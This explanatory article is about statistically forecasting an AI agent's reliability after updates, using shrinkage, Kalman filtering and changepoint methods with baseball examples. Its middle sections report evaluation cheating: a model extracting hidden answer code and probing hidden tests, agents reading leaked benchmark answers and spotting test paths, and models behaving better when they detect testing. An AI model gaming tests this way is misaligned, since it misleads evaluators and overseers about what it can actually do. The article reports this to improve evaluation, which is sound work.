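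The traditional remedy is to choose the number of tasks in advance and ignore the results until the end, which can be hard when customers are waiting for the fix. The alternative is a sequential test, which remains valid however often the tester checks the results.

One such test uses the Bayes factor as a running total. To compare a 90% agent with an 80% one, the tester starts at 1 on the first task after the update, then multiplies by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, after each success and by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, after each failure. If the agent still succeeds on 80% of tasks, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939. The tester can therefore check after every task and stop as soon as the total reaches 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm.

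After 28 successes and 2 failures, the total is 6.8, so the test isn't finished. Ten more successes in a row would bring the total past 20. If the update had raised the rate to 90%, the whole test would take about 80 tasks on average.

The Bayes factor of 6.8 is correct for a forecaster who sees every result since the update, even if the developers stopped because the score looked good. Their decision depended only on results the forecaster can also see, so it adds no information about the agent. But the raw success rate tends to be too high if they stopped at a peak. The count also has to begin at a point that nobody chose for its results, such as the release of the update, because starting it at the beginning of a lucky streak introduces the winner's curse.

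### When the test has changed

Suppose the agent's first 1,000 tasks were half simple requests, on which it succeeded 95% of the time, and half difficult ones, on which it succeeded 65% of the time. Of the latest thirty, 27 were simple and 3 were difficult. The agent succeeded on 26 of the simple ones and 2 of the difficult ones, or 93% overall. Weighting the two recent success rates equally, to match the original mix of tasks, gives 81%. Three difficult tasks are too few for a good estimate, but the breakdown shows that the missing evidence is about difficult tasks. This check takes little work as long as someone recorded what kind of task each one was.

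The harness can change too. As Devstral-2's scores showed, a new harness alone could make a model seem to improve enormously. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows how this can happen through ordinary maintenance. It scores agents on two benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that often require browsing the web. When the researchers inspected their harness, they found a file containing the correct answer to each GAIA question in a directory the agent could read. Agents could also look up the answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and in many cases they did. Some file paths also included "gaia-benchmark", so agents could tell which test they were taking.

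The researchers closed all three routes, which should lower scores if it has any effect. They also repaired faults in the harness, which should raise scores. Agents had failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and they had a function for reading certain files but none for writing them. GAIA scores from before and after the changes are therefore not comparable, and a list of the changes isn't enough to predict whether the total will rise or fall. The researchers would have to run an old model in the new harness to find out.

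They had also made a mistake in one of their formulas. Their measure of consistency is supposed to be 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The original formula compared the spread of an agent's results with the largest possible spread for its success rate, but it used a version of the variance that is too large by a factor of K/(K − 1) when the agent makes K attempts. As a result, any task with mixed results scored 0. The corrected formula is

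consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five now scores 0.36 on that task, instead of 0. Since tasks with unanimous results still score 1, the correction can only raise an agent's average. Someone who compared an old agent's score from before the correction with a new agent's score from after it might see an improvement in consistency that is entirely due to algebra.

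The tracker's main conclusion still held after these repairs. Princeton researchers report that newer models are clearly more accurate, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. They also found that removing tasks with grading errors raises safety and predictability scores for almost every agent, even though the agents themselves have not changed.

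One way to check for all of these changes is to run the old version on the new test, under the new scoring rules. Developers sometimes do this. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 includes results for earlier models on a set of challenging tests, which OpenAI had already introduced because models were scoring close to the maximum on the previous ones. OpenAI warns that these results come from the latest versions of the earlier models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. A forecaster should therefore take both models' scores from the same report, rather than subtract a launch-day score from a new one.

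### One model, three scores

Sometimes evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

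| How cheating attempts count | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Whether Sol looks like an advance depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would put Sol far ahead of both.

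Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure correctly measures whether the model did the task as instructed, but it can underestimate how well the model would do where there was nothing to exploit, because it might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models.

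A small run can have the same problem. Suppose the example agent got three of its 28 successes by finding the expected answer in a log file. Its score is 28 out of 30 (93%) if those three count as successes, 25 out of 30 (83%) if they count as failures, and 25 out of 27 (93%) if the evaluators drop them. If customers' requests don't come with an answer in a log file, the agent would have to do those three tasks properly. Nobody knows how many it would manage, so its score could be anywhere from 83% to 93%.

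Developers usually read the records of failed attempts, but to find such cases they have to read the successful ones too. They should also read the old version's successes. If the old version also found answers in log files and nobody noticed, counting only the new version's shortcuts as failures would make an unchanged agent look worse. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so both versions need the same ones.

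### Systems fitted to the test

An update can improve an agent's performance on a test much more than its performance elsewhere. Suppose the agent fails the same 200 of the original 1,000 tasks every time, so luck isn't involved. The developers go through these failures and add instructions that correct 150 of them, raising the agent's success rate on those 1,000 tasks from 80% to 95%. But only 50 of the corrections fix a general problem, such as misreading dates, while the other 100 work only for the particular request. On new requests of the same kind, the agent will succeed about 85% of the time, so the real improvement is about a third of the apparent one.

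Developers can learn from an agent's failures, but they should measure the improvement on failures they didn't study. Before starting work on the fix, they can set aside a random half of the failed tasks and not look at them. If the updated agent succeeds on 75% of the tasks they studied and 25% of the ones they set aside, 25% is the better guide to what customers will get. They should also rerun the old version on the half they set aside, since it may succeed on some of those tasks by luck.

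With public benchmarks, developers may not know that the model has seen the answers. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination. Baack and colleagues note that most popular benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions. The major AI conferences take five or six months from the submission deadline to publication, and questions that are already online can end up in training data during that time. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its contents, by knowing how the test works and optimising for it.

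Forecasters can check whether a higher score reflects a more reliable system by using questions written after the developers finished training the model. They can also change details that shouldn't matter. Researchers at Princeton University recommend tests that rename data fields, reorder responses or introduce faults. If the updated agent loses its advantage over the old version when a field called "customer_id" becomes "client_number", the update probably fitted the agent to the test's details instead of making it more reliable.

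A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, in which case its score won't carry over to ordinary use. New test questions may not expose this, because the model may detect that those are a test too. The buyer can instead have people judge how the agent handled a random sample of real customer requests, and compare that success rate with the one from the test.

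## Weighing recent results against the earlier record

If the buyer has checked for all of these problems and found none, the forecaster still has to combine 28 successes out of 30 (93.3%) with 800 out of 1,000 (80%). A sensible forecast will usually fall between the two rates. How close it should be to either one depends on how much the success rate usually changes from one version of the agent to the next, which these results don't show.

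### The beta-binomial update

The forecaster starts with a prior for the new version's success rate, p. The most convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The probability of s successes in n independent tasks is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the updated density is proportional to the product of these two expressions, so it is another Beta distribution, with the s successes added to a and the n − s failures added to b.

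The prior has a mean of m = a/(a + b). Its strength is κ = a + b, the number of tasks' worth of evidence it counts for. The forecast is the mean of the posterior:

forecast = (a + s) / (κ + n) = [κ / (n + κ)] × m + [n / (n + κ)] × (s / n)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the new success rate, with weight n / (n + κ) on the new data. Statisticians call the effect shrinkage because it pulls the observed result toward the prior mean, more strongly when the sample is small.

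If the forecaster pools all the old tasks with the new ones, κ is 1,000, the thirty new results get 3% of the weight, and the forecast is 80.4%. If the prior counts as only 20 tasks, κ is 20, the new results get 60% of the weight, and the forecast is 88%. Both priors have a mean of 80%, so the difference between the forecasts comes from κ.

One way to choose κ is to estimate how much success rates vary between versions. A Beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(κ + 1). If success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across versions, then 0.8 × 0.2/(κ + 1) = 0.05², which gives κ = 63 and a forecast of 84.3%.

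| Standard deviation between versions | Prior strength | Weight on the new run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 1,000 tasks | 3% | 80.4% |
| 2 points | 399 | 7% | 80.9% |
| 5 points | 63 | 32% | 84.3% |
| 8.7 points | 20 | 60% | 88.0% |
| 10 points | 15 | 67% | 88.9% |

Pooling goes wrong because it treats the thousand old tasks as evidence about the new version. They are very good evidence of the old version's reliability, but they don't show how the update changed it. If the old record had 100,000 tasks with the same 80% success rate, pooling would lower the forecast to 80.0%, even though the extra 99,000 tasks contain no information about the update.

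The 84.3% forecast is also quite uncertain. With a prior strength of 63, the 95% interval for the new version's success rate runs from about 76% to 91%. And n should be the number of independent results. If the thirty tasks came from ten customers whose requests succeed or fail together, n is effectively 10 and the forecast falls to 81.8%.

### Estimating the spread from past updates

The best source for the 5-point figure is the record of earlier updates. Using past results to set the prior is called empirical Bayes.

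Suppose the developers have released eight earlier updates, and each time they tested the old and new versions on separate samples of 200 tasks. The eight measured changes have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, or a variance of 41 squared points. Some of that variance is sampling noise. At a success rate of 80%, the score on 200 tasks has a variance of 8, so the difference between two scores has a variance of 16. Subtracting 16 from 41 leaves a variance of 25 for the real changes, which is a standard deviation of 5 points.

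Skipping the subtraction would make versions seem to differ more than they do and would give the new run too much weight. If past updates raised the success rate by 2 points on average, the forecaster should also centre the prior on 82% instead of 80%, which raises the forecast to 85.9%.

Eight updates are too few to estimate the spread of the true changes precisely. If those changes follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their spread runs from 1.4 to 12.4 points, so the forecast could be anywhere from 80.5% to about 90%. This imprecision is the method's main practical weakness, and I don't think any choice of formula can remove it.

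When the samples are small or unequal, subtracting variances works poorly, and it is better to fit the Beta distribution that makes all the past counts most probable. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used this method, with a mixture of several Beta distributions, to estimate how success probabilities vary across the tasks in a benchmark. From five attempts per task, they predicted measures such as pass^60, the chance of succeeding on all of sixty attempts. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 when they used each task's raw success rate. On a set of 30 competition maths tasks, the error was 4.8 points instead of 12.9. A larger set should give a better estimate of the spread, though the two sets also differed in difficulty and in the models tested. A forecaster could fit the same model with versions in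 place of tasks, but few developers have released even thirty versions of an agent.

### Shrinkage in baseball

The best-known tests of shrinkage come from baseball, where forecasters can compare their predictions with hundreds of later results. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is a success rate, calculated as hits divided by at-bats.

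They first converted the averages to a scale on which each one has a noise variance of about 1. On that scale, they used

estimate = group mean + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (player's result − group mean)

where k is the number of players and V is the sum of their squared distances from the group mean. If all 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a V of about 17. The actual V was 19, so nearly all of the spread between players looked like luck. The formula therefore kept only 21% of each player's distance from the mean, which corresponds to a prior strength of about 170 at-bats.

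The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, and shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. One of the exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He started at .400, the formula predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346.

They also tried limiting how far the formula could move any one player's estimate. One limit gave a much better prediction for Clemente, .351, but raised the total error to 5.8. A looser limit predicted .334 for him and reduced the total error to 4.5. Results from only 18 players are weak evidence for any particular limit, but limiting the adjustment is useful when a forecaster has outside reasons to think a system is exceptional.

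A larger test gave a similar result. Brown's *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (2008) used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict 567 players' batting averages for the rest of it. Predicting the overall mean for everyone was more accurate than using each player's own average. The best shrinkage method had about 40% less squared error than the overall mean. Some other shrinkage methods did much worse, including one closely related to a method Efron and Morris had used to estimate disease rates in cities with unequal sample sizes.

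Brown also varied the length of the record. After one month, the best method was to ignore a player's own results and predict the average of his group (pitchers or everyone else). After five months, a player's own average did almost as well as the group average for players who weren't pitchers, and some shrinkage methods did noticeably better.

### Marcel and the weight of older seasons

These studies used results from a single season. A forecaster with results from several seasons, or several versions of an agent, also has to decide how quickly to reduce the weight of older ones. *Marcel, The Monkey, Forecasting System* (TangoTiger, 2003) describes Marcel, a deliberately simple baseball forecasting system that uses fixed weights. For hitters, it counts each plate appearance (a turn at bat) from last season five times, each one from the season before four times, and each one from the season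 before that three times. It then adds 1,200 plate appearances of league-average performance and makes a small adjustment for age.

TangoTiger's *The 2004 Marcels* (2004) forecasts the home-run rate of Carlos Beltran, who had hit 24, 29 and 26 home runs in 680, 722 and 602 plate appearances. His weighted totals are 318 home runs in 7,938 plate appearances. The method then adds 1,200 plate appearances at the league-average rate, which contribute 34.4 home runs, so the forecast rate is 352.4/9,138, or 3.86%. Beltran's own record gets 87% of the weight, while the record of a player with only 100 plate appearances in each season would get 50%.

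The Hardball Times' *Evaluating The 2014 Projection Systems* compared Marcel, a baseball projection system, with four others that are more elaborate. Marcel came last, but its average error on a measure of overall batting performance was 0.0289, against 0.0274 for the best system. For veterans, it tied for second place. Marcel was much worse for players with little major-league experience, partly because it ignores minor-league results.

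Marcel's structure is useful for forecasting the reliability of AI agents, but its numbers don't transfer. Brown found it reasonably accurate to treat a batter's underlying success rate as constant over a season, whereas developers can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The structure gives recent results more weight and adds a fixed amount of average performance, which pulls short records further toward the average than long ones.

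### Smoothing and the Kalman gain

Exponential smoothing is a way to make old results lose weight gradually. After each new batch of results, the forecaster calculates

new estimate = old estimate + α × (new result − old estimate)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the latest batch gets 30% of the weight, the one before it 21%, and the one before that 14.7%. The rule is easy to use, but it doesn't specify α, and it gives a batch of 30 tasks the same weight as a batch of 3,000.

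The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates the weight afresh for each batch and calls it the gain. It needs three variances. P is the uncertainty in the old estimate, Q is how much the true rate tends to drift between batches, and R is the noise in the new result. For the example agent, in squared percentage points, the steps are:

1. Start with the old estimate, 80%. A score on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of 1.3 points, so P is 1.6.
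2. Add the drift. If versions differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, Q is 25, and the uncertainty about the new version is P + Q = 26.6.
3. Find the noise in the new result. The average of p(1 − p) over the prior is about 0.1575, and dividing by 30 tasks gives R = 52.5.
4. Calculate the gain, (P + Q)/(P + Q + R) = 26.6/79.1 = 0.34.
5. Move the estimate by that fraction of the gap: 80 + 0.34 × 13.3 = 84.5%.
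6. Multiply the uncertainty from step 2 by (1 − gain) to get the new P, ready for the next batch.

The beta-binomial forecast was 84.3% because it took the old rate to be exactly 80%. Setting P to zero makes the same assumption in the filter. The gain is then 25/77.5, or 0.323, which equals 30/93, and the filter also forecasts 84.3%. The two forecasts match because a Beta prior's strength equals the noise variance of a single task divided by the variance between versions, which here is 0.1575/0.0025 = 63. Powers (2024), in *Projections*, lecture notes on baseball analytics, gives the same ratio as the ideal amount of league-average performance to add to a player's record.

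The length of the old record has little effect on the filter's forecast. With 100,000 old tasks, P is almost zero and the forecast is 84.3%, 0.2 percentage points lower than with 1,000. With 100 old tasks, P is 16 and the forecast rises to 85.9%, because the forecaster is less sure that the old rate was 80%.

More drift or a less certain old estimate raises the gain, and a noisier new result lowers it. Powers, in notes he labels unfinished, gets the effect of noise backwards by recommending less weight on old seasons when the data are noisier. If the developers have released four updates since the last test and the changes were independent, the forecaster should add Q four times, which doubles the standard deviation of the drift to 10 points.

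Suppose the developers release an update every month and the buyer scores thirty tasks each time. The gain rises from 0.34 to 0.45, then 0.48, and settles at about 0.49, because each estimate is now based on short runs instead of a thousand tasks. Once the gain stops changing, the Kalman filter is the same as exponential smoothing with α = 0.49.

### Many tasks and many models

So far, each version has had a single success rate. A buyer with results for many kinds of task and many versions can estimate everything together in a multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed model. A simple one is

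log(p / (1 − p)) = average + version effect + task effect

The model treats the version effects as draws from one bell curve and the task effects as draws from another, and it estimates the width of both curves from the data. Each version's estimate then shrinks toward the average, and it shrinks more when that version has less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it falls between assuming that all versions are the same (complete pooling) and analysing each one separately (no pooling).

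A multilevel model helps most when some kinds of task have far fewer results than others. If the agent has handled only five refund requests since the update and succeeded on all five, an estimate based on those results alone would be 100%. A multilevel model would combine them with the old refund record and, if the forecaster includes an effect for each kind of task, with how much the agent has improved on other requests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies such models to deciding when to end an evaluation, notes that this partial pooling gives steadier estimates than either pooling all the data or estimating each group separately, especially when sample sizes differ.

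*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with two models and three question-answering tasks, one of which has few questions. A standard resampling method gave a 95% interval of −5.9 to 1.0 points for the difference between the models. The interval includes zero even though the models differ, because the small task added so much noise. A multilevel statistical model with prior information about the tasks reduced the effect of that noise.

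In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of accuracy on questions outside the benchmarks were close to those from simple averages, but had narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, although the mixed models also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

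Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report* compares two sets of questions on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. One set is about simple data tables, and the other is about whether logical arguments are valid. The AI models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. A buyer could use the same breakdown to decide whether the next test needs more tasks or more runs of each task.

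If the buyer has results for only two versions of the agent, a multilevel model's estimate of the spread between versions will depend almost entirely on the prior, however many tasks each version attempted. Adding results for 22 models from different developers wouldn't solve this, because those models may differ from each other by much more or much less than one agent changes in an update.

### Which past updates to compare with

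A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to build the prior. For a new version of an agent, it could be that agent's earlier updates, other companies' updates to similar agents, or only updates that changed the same component.

The choice of which past updates to use can matter more than the statistics. Suppose the developers have made 40 updates. Thirty were edits to the agent's instructions, and the resulting changes in success rate had a standard deviation of 2 points. The other ten replaced the underlying model, and those changes had a standard deviation of 10 points. Across all 40, the standard deviation is 5.3 points, and 28 successes out of 30 lead to a forecast of 84.6%. But the forecast should be 80.9% if the latest update was an edit to the instructions, and 88.9% if it was a new model.

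Brown's data show the same problem. The overall first-half batting average was .240, but pitchers averaged .153 and everyone else .255. If a pitcher was hitting .160, shrinking his average toward .240 would move it in the wrong direction. The Marcel forecasts had a similar problem with inexperienced players in the Hardball Times comparison. Marcel assigned the league average to anyone with no major-league record, and its forecasts for the whole group of rookies averaged .307 on a measure where the players averaged .291.

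Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases, so their spread is harder to estimate. A reasonable compromise is to start with the narrowest class that has a few dozen updates, then shrink its estimated spread toward that of a wider class. If no class has that many, the forecaster can calculate the forecast under two or three plausible spreads and report the range. The forecaster should choose the class before looking at the new score, because someone who has seen the score can easily find a class that justifies whatever forecast they drew from it.

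For other problems, AI evaluation researchers have used priors worth far fewer than 63 tasks. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior worth only two observations to predict how AI systems will do on benchmarks they haven't yet attempted. A weak prior suits that problem because a system's success rate can be near zero on one benchmark and near 100% on another. With a mean of 50%, a prior worth two observations has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. For the example agent, such a prior would give a forecast of 90.6%, but only because it ignores the previous version's 80% success rate.

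### Choosing weights by their results

Forecasters can use past updates to help choose the prior strength. Using only the first thirty results from each update, they can forecast the tasks that followed with prior strengths of, say, 10, 30, 60, 200 and 1,000, and see which would have predicted best. Powers recommends this kind of search for choosing how much league-average performance to add and how quickly old seasons lose weight. TangoTiger had evidence for Marcel's hitter weights but called its pitcher weights "an educated guess".

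The comparison needs a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the true success rate is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the unavoidable noise of individual tasks, and the second is the error in the forecast. The average score is therefore lowest when q equals p.

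The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily than the Brier score does. When a task fails, forecasts of a 99% and a 99.9% chance of success get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score is therefore more useful for agents that rarely fail, where the difference between one failure in a hundred and one in a thousand matters a lot.

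One update can't show which prior strength is best. If the example agent goes on to succeed on 880 of the next 1,000 tasks, the 88% forecast gets the best Brier score, 0.106, compared with 0.107 for the 84.3% forecast and 0.111 for the 80.4% forecast. If it succeeds on 800, the order reverses, with scores of 0.166, 0.162 and 0.160. A thousand tasks give a good estimate of the new success rate, but they provide only one example of how much an update can change that rate.

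Baseball forecasts have the same limitation. In *Forecasting 2006* (2006), TangoTiger looked back at 13 hitters for whom the Marcel system had forecast 28 to 30 home runs each. They averaged 29.5, but individual totals ranged from 16 to 51. Someone who judged Marcel by only one of those players could have concluded that its forecasts were far too high or far too low.

Ergun and colleagues compared five prior strengths on 79 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark. They scored forecasts made after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results and took a weighted average of the scores. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.250.

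| Prior strength | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.209 |
| 32 | 0.229 |

A prior strength of two gave the best forecasts, although the differences between neighbouring values were small. Using millions of earlier results to set the prior mean was no better than starting every forecast at 50%.

Ergun and colleagues had tuned their method on these same 79 pairings, so they describe the comparison as exploratory. When a forecaster tries many prior strengths on the same past updates, the best-scoring one tends to look better than it is (the winner's curse), so the forecaster should choose the strength using earlier updates and score it on later ones. With only a few updates, the forecaster can leave out one at a time, choose the strength using the others, and score the forecast for the one left out.

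### Large, sudden changes

All of these methods assume that the latest change resembles past ones. If changes in the success rate have a standard deviation of 5 points, most updates move it by a few points and almost none move it by 20. This fits poorly with software in which a single bug causes most of the failures, because fixing that bug could raise the success rate by 20 points in one update.

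Suppose such a bug existed, the developers fixed it, and the agent then succeeded on 99 of its next 100 tasks. With a prior strength of 63, the forecast would be 91.7%. If the true success rate is now 99%, that forecast is more than 7 points too low and would need hundreds more tasks to catch up.

Very different patterns of change can also have the same standard deviation. Suppose three-quarters of updates leave the success rate unchanged, and the rest move it by 10 points, half up and half down. The standard deviation is again 5 points. After 28 successes out of 30, Bayes' rule gives a 53% chance that the agent's success rate is now 90% and a 47% chance that it is still 80%, with almost no chance that it fell. The average is 85.2%, close to the beta-binomial forecast of 84.3%, but the agent's actual rate is unlikely to be near 85%. If the agent then succeeds on 27 of the next 30 tasks, the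 forecast rises to 87.7%, while the beta-binomial forecast rises only to 85.7%.

The five baseball forecasting systems in the Hardball Times comparison all missed large improvements. For players whose batting measure rose by at least .030 in 2014, the average forecasts were between .303 and .308, but those players averaged .341. This gap overstates the problem, because the players were selected after their results were known, and some were just lucky. Even so, a method that shrinks every new result toward past results will be slow to reflect real improvements.

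Before averaging the new result with the old estimate, the forecaster can check whether the gap between them is unusually large by dividing it by √(P + Q + R), its standard deviation under the model. For 28 out of 30, the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. For 99 out of 100, it is about 3, which should be rare if the 5-point figure is right. The forecaster should then consider whether the success rate has jumped, using methods designed to detect sudden changes.

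## Judging whether the underlying rate has changed

A forecaster who suspects a jump can compare two specific hypotheses. For the example agent, suppose the update either did nothing, leaving the success rate at 80%, or removed a bug behind three-quarters of the failures, raising it to 95%. (The 95%, and the probability that the fix worked, should come from what the forecaster knows about the bug, which a later section covers.)

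### Two hypotheses for 28 out of 30

An agent with an 80% success rate has a 3.4% chance of scoring exactly 28 out of 30, and an agent with a 95% success rate has a 25.9% chance, so the Bayes factor is 7.7 in favour of the fix. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the fix by 1.19 and each failure multiplies them by 0.25, so one failure cancels about eight successes.

| Prior probability that the fix worked | Posterior probability | Forecast before the run | Forecast after it |
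|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 81.5% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 77% | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| 60% | 92% | 89.0% | 93.8% |

The most sceptical and most optimistic forecasters still differ by 7 points after the run. If the agent also succeeded on its next ten tasks, they would differ by 2.4 points.

### When the new rate is unknown

Few forecasters could say in advance that a working fix would produce a rate of exactly 95%. Suppose they know only that it would be between 80% and 100%, with every value equally likely. The probability of the score is then its average across that range, 15.5%. The Bayes factor drops to 4.6, and the three forecasts become 83.8%, 87.4% and 89.8%. They fall partly because the evidence is weaker and partly because the best estimate of the new rate, if the fix worked, is now 91% instead of 95%.

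The evidence is weaker because a vague hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible scores. A 95% agent has a 94% chance of scoring 27 or more. If the new rate could be anything from 80% to 100%, that chance is only 62%, and the other 38% falls on lower scores. If a forecaster says only that "something changed" and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then all 31 possible scores are equally likely too. Each has a probability of 3.2%, slightly less than the 3.4% chance that an unchanged agent scores exactly 28, so 28 out of 30 provides no evidence for that hypothesis.

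A precise prediction helps only if it is roughly right. A forecaster who predicted a new rate of 99% would also get a Bayes factor of just under 1, because a 99% agent rarely fails twice in thirty tasks. The highest possible Bayes factor for a single rate is 8.3, at 93.3%, but nobody would have picked that rate without seeing the score first.

### When the date of the change is unknown

Sometimes nobody announces a change. For example, the company that supplies the underlying model may replace it without telling the agent's developers. The forecaster then has to work out whether the rate changed and, if so, when.

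Suppose each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first at a new success rate of 95%, and that the two failures in the latest thirty tasks were the 10th and 20th. A change at the start of the thirty has a Bayes factor of 7.7, but a change five tasks from the end is supported by only five successes and has a Bayes factor of 2.4. The average over all thirty starting points is 3.4. This raises the probability that the rate changed somewhere in those thirty tasks from 3% to about 9%, so the forecast is only about 81%.

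Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an efficient way to do this calculation as each result arrives. A change point is a moment when the underlying rate shifts to a new value, and the run length is the number of tasks since the last one. The algorithm also needs a hazard rate, the probability of a change at each task. For successes and failures, it works like this:

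1. For every possible run length, keep its probability and the successes and failures it covers.
2. When a new result arrives, calculate how probable it was under each run length. If all rates were equally likely at the start of a run, the probability of success after s successes in n tasks is (s + 1)/(n + 2).
3. Multiply each run length's probability by the answer. Move a share equal to the hazard rate to run length zero, meaning a change has just happened, and let the rest carry on to a run one task longer.
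4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%, and update the counts.
5. Forecast the next result by averaging the success rates for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% probability that the agent's current success rate has held for the last 1,000 tasks, 800 of which succeeded, and a 10% probability that it has held for only the last ten, all of which succeeded. The longer run implies a 79.9% chance of success on the next task and the shorter one implies 91.7%, so the weighted forecast is 81.1%. The probability of the shorter run rises to 11.3% if the agent succeeds on that task and falls to 4.4% if it fails.

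The list of run lengths grows with every task, but Adams and MacKay note that the algorithm can drop the least likely ones once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. They demonstrated the method on daily stock returns, measurements from drilling a well, and the dates of coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the run length dropped to zero where the average shifted abruptly. They didn't compare their forecasts with those of other methods, so the examples show that the method can work but not how much accuracy it adds.

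Two of the usual assumptions in Bayesian online changepoint detection suit AI agents badly. Adams and MacKay assume that the new rate is independent of the old one, but an agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks last week is unlikely to succeed on 20% this week. A forecaster can partly correct this by using a Beta prior centred near the agent's usual rate for the period after each possible change. Their examples also use a constant hazard rate, which makes a change equally likely at every step. If the developers publish their release dates, the hazard rate should be much higher on those dates than on other days.

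### How the forecasts differ from smoothing

The beta-binomial forecast in the previous section, with a prior strength of 63 tasks, always moves part of the way toward a new result. A forecaster who allows for a jump can move much further, and can also move back. Here both methods get a second batch of thirty tasks, with the two-hypothesis forecaster starting from a 30% chance that the fix worked:

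| Results since the update | Beta-binomial forecast | Two-hypothesis forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 28 out of 30 | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Then 24 out of 30 | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Or 29 out of 30 | 87.3% | 94.9% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the starting points, since the two-hypothesis forecaster expected 84.5% before seeing any results. The forecasts also respond differently to the second batch. An ordinary batch of 24 almost rules out a 95% success rate, so the two-hypothesis forecast drops by nearly 11 points, while the beta-binomial forecast drops by only one.

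After 99 successes in 100 tasks, the beta-binomial forecast was 91.7%. The two-hypothesis forecast is 95.0%, its maximum. If the forecaster allows any new rate from 80% to 100%, the forecast is 98.0%, because the evidence for a change is so strong that the old record hardly affects the forecast. Smoothing is still the better choice when the rate drifts a little with every update, since there is no single jump to find.

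### CUSUM charts and false alarms

Some buyers only want an alert when the success rate has changed. The usual tool is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. To detect a rise from 80% to 95%, a simple version adds 1 point for each success and subtracts 8 for each failure, because a failure is roughly eight times as strong evidence against the rise as a success is for it. The score never goes below zero, so a long bad record can't hide a recent improvement. The chart signals a change when the score reaches a set threshold.

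A low threshold catches an improvement sooner but also causes more false alarms:

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm at 80% | Average delay after a rise to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 322 tasks | 31 tasks |
| 30 points | 1,929 tasks | 49 tasks |
| 40 points | 10,849 tasks | 67 tasks |

Raising the alarm threshold by 10 points delays the alarm by about 18 tasks but makes false alarms five or six times rarer. A buyer who would respond to an alarm by running a cheap test can choose a threshold of 20 points, but one who would stop having staff check the agent's work should probably choose 40.

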